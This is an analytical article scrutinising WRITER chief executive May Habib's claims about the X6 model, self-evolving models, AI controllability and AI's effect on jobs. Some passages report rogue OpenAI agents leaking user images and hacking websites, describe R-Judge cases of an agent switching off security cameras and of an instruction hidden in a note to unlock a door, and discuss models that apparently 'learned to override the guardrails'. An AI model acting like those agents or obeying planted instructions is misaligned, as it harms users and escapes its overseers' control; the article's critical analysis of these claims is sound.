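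X6 is a much bigger departure, because it is the flagship and WRITER built it on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Du and colleagues explain that a developer once often had to run the whole training process to get a strong model, but that further training of an existing one now "often suffices". They used a small set of machine-generated examples in which an agent completes a task with software tools. They don't give its exact size, but one alternative set they tried had about 608 examples. The training minimised this quantity:

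loss = −average(P × log p) + 0.1 × KL(GLM-5.2 ‖ X6)

p is the probability the model assigns to the next token in an example. P is the same number used as a fixed weight, so the model learns most from tokens to which it already assigns a high probability. KL measures how far X6's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of GLM-5.2. The second term penalises that movement so that X6 gets better at using tools without losing GLM-5.2's existing abilities.

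This is sensible engineering, but it undercuts the disclosure argument, because Habib's question about Goldman Sachs now applies to her own flagship model. Although WRITER can trace every example it added, it depends on what Z.ai chooses to reveal about nearly everything else X6 was trained on.

The control argument holds up better, since Z.ai can't alter WRITER's copy of the weights. But some of what WRITER promised customers has changed. In 2025 Amazon wrote that WRITER's models "never undergo post-training quantization" (storing the parameters less precisely to save memory). The idea was that customers could rely on the behaviour they had tested. X6 comes with a version at 4-bit precision, which a careful customer would have to test separately. Customers who prefer X5 because WRITER trained it from the start can't keep it indefinitely on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Palmyra X5*, in the European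 cloud documentation, gives an end-of-life date of 21 March 2027.

### Two to three times the chips

Habib also defended in-house models on cost. She told Runtime that the big model developers' spending on GPUs, the chips used for training, was "not 100x what we have spent, it's 2x to 3x". She said the rest of their money went on data and labelling.

Public figures for training runs suggest a much larger gap. Writer trained X5, released the following month, on 512 H100 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 344,000 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that is close to the $1 million GPU cost that Writer (2025) announced. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, about 90 times as many. Both figures leave out experiments. Habib gave no amounts and may have been thinking of a cheaper rival such as DeepSeek, which she had just praised. But "2x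 to 3x" is almost certainly wrong for the leading developers in general.

### "AGI doesn't mean God"

In the same interview, Runtime asked Habib whether she believed in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. She replied, "I think it actually doesn't matter." WRITER's term was superintelligence, by which she meant that companies would very soon have technology "that knows more than any one person". She ended by saying, "AGI doesn't mean God. It means super, super good."

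Superintelligence normally means AI far beyond humans in nearly every field, including planning, science and persuasion. Habib's definition is much less demanding. A large insurer's document archive contains more than any one employee knows, and a system that could reliably answer questions from it would arguably qualify. Her prediction that such systems would arrive very soon was therefore fairly safe, and we can infer little from it about whether she expects superintelligence in the usual sense.

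She has a point about her customers. An insurer that wants correct claims decisions can test for them without settling what counts as AGI. The question matters more to governments and the laboratories that train the most capable models, because the precautions they need depend on what those models will be able to do. The remark about God doesn't help them, because an AI system could fall far short of omnipotence and still be very hard to stop.

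Just before the remark about God, Habib said that the system "is controllable" and that it "has to be observable" to work on a large scale. A system is controllable if people can restrict, correct and stop it, and observable if they can see what it is doing. Being observable is a requirement for a good product, but meeting it wouldn't prove that the system is controllable. For example, WRITER's hotel customer might have a perfect log of 20,000 wrong updates. To prevent the rest after the first few, somebody would have to notice those errors, understand what went wrong and be able to halt the agent.

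Reports about OpenAI in September 2026 illustrate the gap. According to Fortune's *AI agents* coverage, "rogue" OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, and a separate research report described further cases of the company's agents hacking websites. Investigators could count the images afterwards, so the agents were observable to some extent, but nobody stopped them in time to prevent the leak.

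Habib probably had in mind a company agent with a few permitted tools, which is easier to contain than a frontier laboratory's most capable systems. But X6 can work unattended for up to eight hours, according to SiliconANGLE, so it could make many errors before anyone reads a log. Habib was more cautious when she spoke to Masters of Scale later in 2025, quoting a colleague as saying that agents "don't follow rules", but that "you can get them to behave".

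### Models that keep learning

Habib told Runtime that the path to superintelligence was self-evolving models, which would learn "from every wrong interaction". WRITER's chief technology officer had described the idea four months earlier. AlShikh (2024), in *Introducing self-evolving models*, explains it with an imaginary phone, the NovaPhone:

1. A user asks for a product page and mentions the phone's "adaptive screen brightness".
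2. The model gives unfamiliar input a high uncertainty score, which marks the feature as something to learn.
3. While it writes the page, it merges the new fact into a memory pool, a store of numbers inside each layer of the network.
4. In later conversations the memory influences the model's answers, with no retraining.

Habib told Masters of Scale that WRITER "got to self evolving models before anybody else", but earlier research makes that hard to accept. *SELF* (2023) used the term for a model that improves by training on its own revised answers. *MEMORYLLM* (February 2024) describes a model with a memory pool in every layer and a self-update step, which is very close to WRITER's description. WRITER didn't originate the idea, though it may have been the first business supplier to pursue it.

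*MEMORYLLM* also shows a drawback of this kind of learning, the gradual loss of old memories. Each update adds K new memory entries and deletes K old ones at random. If a layer holds N entries, the expected share of an old memory that survives t updates is (1 − K/N)^t. With 1% replaced each time, about 37% would be left after 100 updates. AlShikh's post doesn't explain how WRITER's version selects what to discard.

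The NovaPhone doesn't need a self-evolving model either. The company could add the phone's specifications to its knowledge graph, where staff can read, correct or delete them. Difficult insurance claims are a better argument for self-evolving models, because employees know how to handle them but have never written down how. A model that learned from each correction might acquire that skill. AlShikh's evidence that a model's scores rose each time it repeated a benchmark is weaker, because a model that remembered the questions would also improve.

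### The R-Judge result

According to AlShikh's post, self-evolving models scored only 21.3% on a safety test called R-Judge after learning from web data, compared with 66.7% for "traditional methods".

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can recognise danger in what an agent has done. The model analyses each of 569 records of agents at work and labels it safe or unsafe. Human annotators marked 52.7% of the records unsafe. In one record, a user asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices when leaving home, and it switches off the security cameras too. In another, an attacker has hidden an instruction in a note, telling the agent to give a stranger access to a smart lock.

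The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random guessing scores 51.3%, and GPT-4o, the best of the 11 models that Yuan and colleagues tested, scored 74.5%. AlShikh doesn't specify which R-Judge score he used, but if it was F1, his self-evolving models did far worse than guessing. If half of the records they flagged were actually unsafe, an F1 of 21.3% would mean that they caught only about 14% of the unsafe records.

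AlShikh took the result to suggest that the models had "learned to override the guardrails" from their original training. That is possible, but R-Judge can't establish it, because it tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour by an agent, not whether the model would behave unsafely itself. The models may have become worse at recognising unsafe behaviour, or more likely to answer "safe" regardless of the case. To show that they override guardrails, WRITER would have to give them harmful requests before and after the web learning and compare how often they refuse.

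WRITER deserves credit for publishing the figure when no customer or regulator had forced it to. Its proposed safeguards were much less specific. AlShikh pointed to WRITER's existing guardrails and promised "new methods" without describing them. He also wrote that WRITER was keeping the models for internal testing while it developed better protection.

WRITER does not appear to have released its "self-evolving" models. It listed them in the Palmyra family when it launched X5 in April 2025, but the listing does not show that customers could use one. X6 was trained on a fixed set of examples, and its technical report describes no learning after release.

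A release would also make it harder for WRITER to keep promises that matter to its customers. The company says it never trains on customer data, yet AlShikh imagined a support model that learns from all of a company's existing customer interactions. WRITER would need to keep each customer's memory separate and be able to erase it. Testing would be harder still, because a self-evolving model could change noticeably within days of a bank approving it.

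## Jobs and the warning that companies must rebuild

In March 2025, Habib told This Week in Fintech that with "the technology that exists just today", most organisations' present work "can be done with 10% of the headcount". As for the other 90%, she said there was "a lot of work to invent". She said anyone who expected AI to destroy jobs on a massive scale had "very little faith in humanity".

The podcast's written summary has a softer version, an undated forecast that 10% of the staff will "eventually" be enough. The transcript is better evidence of what she said, and there she used the word "today", which makes it a claim about what companies could already do in early 2025.

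### The work to invent

Habib's two statements fit together only if companies find new work for the people they no longer need. Take a company with 1,000 employees, where 100 can now do all the old work. If everyone works at the new level of productivity, then:

jobs = 1,000 × 0.10 × (new output ÷ old output)

The company needs 100 people if output stays the same and 200 if it doubles. To keep all 1,000, it has to produce ten times as much and find customers for it.

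Lower prices would attract some of those customers. Suppose wages are half of the company's costs, the AI is free and the company passes on the whole saving. Its price would fall by 45%, and buyers would have to buy ten times as much. That is conceivable for translation, which many people would use more if it were cheaper. It is very hard to imagine for insurance claims, because people don't fall ill more often when an insurer can process their claims cheaply.

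Habib herself used the example of insurance claims. She told This Week in Fintech that a system for deciding claims had to process 700 patient files an hour, each 700 pages long. It also had to be reliable, because the customer "might be switching off a 400 person operation that sits in the Philippines". She mentioned the operation only to explain why the software had to perform well, and did not say what would happen to the 400 people. The insurer might use the savings to launch new products and hire staff for them, but those jobs could easily be in another country and require different skills, so total employment could hold up even if these workers lost their livelihoods.

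Habib's February 2026 op-ed in Fortune makes the premise harder to defend. In it, she urges leaders to revisit plans they once rejected with excuses such as "We can't scale customer success without hiring 50 more people". She also suggests entering new markets with an agent to handle language, support and compliance. Both ideas would help a company grow, but the first does so by avoiding those 50 hires. If agents can do both the old work and the new, higher output won't bring back the other 90%. Her optimism depends on there being a great deal of valuable work that only people can do.

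Companies seem to find more for their existing staff to do. Fortune (2026) reported in March that executives were using the time AI saved to demand more output from the same employees. This partly supports Habib, although a heavier workload differs somewhat from the creative future she describes.

The best available forecast suggests otherwise. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years but output by only 0.8%. Firms need fewer people when output grows more slowly than productivity, and the executives expected to cut employment by 0.7%. That is a tiny loss compared with 90%, but Habib's argument depends on output keeping pace with productivity. Employees were more hopeful and expected AI to raise employment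 by 0.5%.

### A failure of leadership

If a tenth of the staff could already do the work in March 2025, many companies should have made enormous gains by the following year, but most had not. Habib explains why in the 2026 op-ed: "this isn't a tech failure. It's a failure of leadership to adapt." She argues that companies promoted people for managing large hierarchies, and that these leaders have used AI to speed up old processes. She wants them to start again from the result they need, removing approvals that only pass information along and using an agent in place of meetings held only to keep people informed.

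She would rebuild jobs in a similar way. A manager would take one role, remove every task an agent can do, and rewrite the rest around setting direction, making judgement calls and being accountable for the result. Promotion would depend on how much people achieve with AI, and experience would count for less.

"Too many leaders are focused on job loss," Habib writes. If an agent can replace a person or a whole team, she asks what that implies about the job the company designed for them. The job may well have been dull, but the arithmetic from the 1,000-person company applies here too. Ten analysts who each write a weekly report can't all become supervisors of reports unless the company wants far more reports or has other decisions for them to make.

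Her own customers' experience gives her diagnosis some support. She told This Week in Fintech about an asset manager that had rebuilt its fund reporting with agents, where the delay had little to do with the quality of the model. The company took about a year to get the technology and data ready, then faced a second "big mountain", changing a process that 300 people carried out by hand.

But blaming leaders for failed projects also protects the supplier, whose software still gets the credit when projects succeed. Habib doesn't compare companies that used the same software with and without rebuilding their processes around it, which would help separate the effect of the software from that of leadership. Unreliable models are an obvious alternative explanation for the failures, since an agent whose work needs constant checking saves much less labour.

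### Against layoffs

In April 2026 Habib told the HumanX conference in San Francisco that Fortune 500 bosses were having a "collective panic attack" about AI and jobs. Arab News' report from the event, *‘Stop hiring humans’?*, quotes only those three words, so it isn't clear whether she thought the panic was justified. The title comes from an advertisement at the entrance.

She was clearer in a press release the same month, saying, "Layoffs are not a viable AI strategy" (WRITER, 2026). She said the companies gaining an advantage were redesigning their operations around people and agents working together. She reportedly also called layoffs lazy in an interview with Yahoo Finance, but the press release is firmer evidence of her view. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the word "lazy" in May about executives who blame AI for job cuts, according to *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs*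 (Shibu, 2026). Habib and Huang both sell AI and would suffer if the public came to associate it with unemployment.

*90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the business professor Mark Ma, whose findings independently support Habib's position. Ma found that layoffs tied to AI damage employees' attitudes towards the technology, which are among the strongest predictors of whether it makes a firm more productive. Ma also found that share prices barely moved, on average, when companies announced such layoffs. This is good evidence against cutting staff to impress investors, but the cuts might still save a company money over several years.

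Arab News reports that Salesforce, whose venture arm invested in WRITER, laid off 4,000 customer support workers and said that AI now handled half of the work.

### The survey and its headline

Habib's remark about layoffs accompanied WRITER's second annual survey of AI at work. WRITER ran the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, polling 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the US and western Europe. Employees had to be using generative AI at work already, and executives had to be at companies that allowed it.

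WRITER claimed in a headline that 60% of companies "plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI", but the figure is the share of executives who said they planned to lay off people who can't or won't use it. Several executives may work for the same company, and a marketing chief's intention is not necessarily company policy. The headline also omits the people who can't use AI, who may need to be trained rather than warned.

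The survey also found that only 29% of executives had seen a significant return from generative AI, and only 23% from agents, WRITER's main product. Nearly half called adoption at their company a massive disappointment, 39% had no formal plan for earning revenue from AI, and 75% said their company's strategy was more for show than for guidance. These answers are consistent with Habib's complaint about leadership, but weak products could also explain them. More than a third of executives weren't very confident that they could shut down a rogue agent, which casts some doubt on her earlier assurance that such systems are controllable.

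Some of the figures are inconsistent. Most executives (87%) said that the best AI users were at least five times as productive as colleagues who weren't embracing it. Yet the best users reported saving nearly nine hours a week, compared with two for the slowest adopters. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do roughly a fifth more work than the slow adopters. Better quality might explain some of the remaining difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

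WRITER also reported that 29% of employees admit to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. The examples of sabotage include using unapproved tools, which is often a sign of enthusiasm for AI.

The survey was part of WRITER's marketing. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* repeats the "60% of companies" wording and quotes a WRITER vice president praising the firm for "driving lead velocity" (the speed of gaining potential customers). The same executive says the two companies' latest survey generated more than 100 media mentions and 1.2 billion impressions in four weeks. This gave both companies a reason to choose the most alarming headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

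### What has happened to employment

Economists asked similar questions in almost the same months and got very different answers. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, March 2026) reports results from a survey that the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond run with Duke University, plus a smaller supplementary sample. The US Census Bureau surveyed a much broader range of businesses, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) collects the answers.

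| Survey | Respondents | Effect of AI on jobs so far | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRITER | 1,200 executives at companies that allow AI | 69% say their company is making layoffs due to AI | 60% plan to lay off people who can't or won't use AI |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 748 executives, mostly in finance | Negligible in 2025 | Close to zero in 2026; a 0.8% cut at large companies |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Nine in ten report none over three years | A 0.7% cut over three years |
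| Census Bureau, from Tabarrok | US businesses of all sizes | Over six months, 95.7% report no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease | Not given |

Part of the gap comes from the questions asked. A company that lays off five people because of AI and hires six others would count towards WRITER's 69%, even though its headcount would rise. WRITER also left out companies that don't allow AI, whereas only about 18% of the businesses in the Census survey used it. But 69% is still so far from the other results that it is a poor guide to the wider economy.

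The cut that large firms expected in 2026 would eliminate 80 jobs at a company of 10,000 people. Habib's 10% claim implies that the same company could do its present work without 9,000 of its employees. She was right that AI had not caused mass unemployment, but the same evidence counts against her claim about what companies could already do. However, Baslandze and colleagues found that companies expected clerical workers to make up a smaller share of their staff by 2028, with more skilled technical workers taking their place, which is closer to her picture of changing roles.

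Most of those answers date from last winter, and agents have improved greatly since. The newer evidence is more mixed. In September, the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reported that more than 60% of service firms in its region used AI, up from 40% a year earlier. According to the summary that Human Progress reprinted, layoffs remained uncommon and retraining was the main response, though some firms had reduced hiring. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) noted that by October the Federal Reserve's field reports showed AI starting to eliminate jobs in five of its 12 districts.

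Surveys of workers have so far found few jobs lost directly to AI. In an August poll of 1,250 employed adults, described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), about 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created. The poll left out anyone who was still unemployed, so it probably understates the losses. Revell's *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (2026) reports a Gallup finding that only 1% of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason. Many cited restructuring, which AI can cause.

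Announced job cuts look worse. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN's Chinese summary of the data, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is only about 0.1% of American jobs, and some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that total announced cuts fell by 41%.

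The November figures include job cuts close to WRITER's own market. Insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly total on record. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that insurers and consumer-goods makers were now tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done. Habib asks companies to do this, and in these cases it comes with job cuts. Total US employment fell by 6,000 that month, but unemployment also fell, to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month of mixed figures can't show how AI is affecting the labour market.

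### "They literally will die"

Habib told This Week in Fintech that some account leaders at consultancies had made "a cottage industry" of scaring chief executives. She said the fear then spreads downwards until AI teams that are doing good work have to defend their work against a consultant's slide. She predicted that a business model based on "breeding insecurity" would not last.

Earlier in the same interview, she said companies had to rebuild themselves around AI "because if they don't, they literally will die". She did not think a company could survive "the next decade" without reinventing all its core operations. The podcast's summary changed this to "this decade", which moves the deadline from about 2035 to 2030.

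The two positions are compatible. Habib's complaint was partly about consultants who create anxiety without leaving the client better able to build anything, whereas she wants customers to take ownership of their systems. A warning can also be both frightening and true. A company would be in serious trouble if it ignored a rival that really could do the same work with a tenth of the staff.

But she gave no evidence for the ten-year deadline and named no company that had failed for this reason. She said there were "so few true transformational stories in financial services right now", which means few banks or insurers yet faced a transformed competitor. Banks and insurers also have licences, capital and long-term customers, so a slow adopter seems more likely to lose business gradually than to fail within ten years.

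WRITER's publicity also uses the fear Habib criticises. Its survey release reported that 64% of chief executives worry about losing their jobs over AI, and her op-ed calls this "a brutal sink-or-swim moment" for leaders. Consultancies publish similar material. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports a Mercer survey in which nearly all chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. If one of these surveys breeds insecurity, the other probably does too.

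The survival warning helps WRITER sell. A department buying a writing tool can compare prices and put off the decision, but a chief executive who fears for the company may approve a large contract quickly. Habib said the change was "not about buying software" and required a partner to work closely with the customer. That requirement favours a supplier of a complete platform over one selling a cheaper tool for a single task. WRITER competes with consultancies for the chief executive's attention, though it also works with Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and KPMG. Habib may still believe the warning, but customers should ask for evidence before they accept her timetable.

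### No policy for displaced workers

Former US vice president Al Gore took a different view of the job risk at the HumanX conference where Habib spoke of panic. According to Arab News, he said that "we should be preparing" to lose jobs in several kinds of knowledge work. He called for a plan to identify threatened jobs and help workers move to new ones. He argued that the mistake with globalisation was failing to prepare for its consequences.

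Habib doesn't appear to have proposed any public policy for people who lose their jobs to AI. Her 2024 op-ed gave governments the final responsibility for common guardrails, but her 2026 op-ed leaves the future of work to company leaders and mentions neither retraining programmes nor unemployment benefits. Company leaders can redesign jobs for the employees they keep, but if the insurer did switch off its operation in the Philippines, the 400 people there would need help from outside the company.
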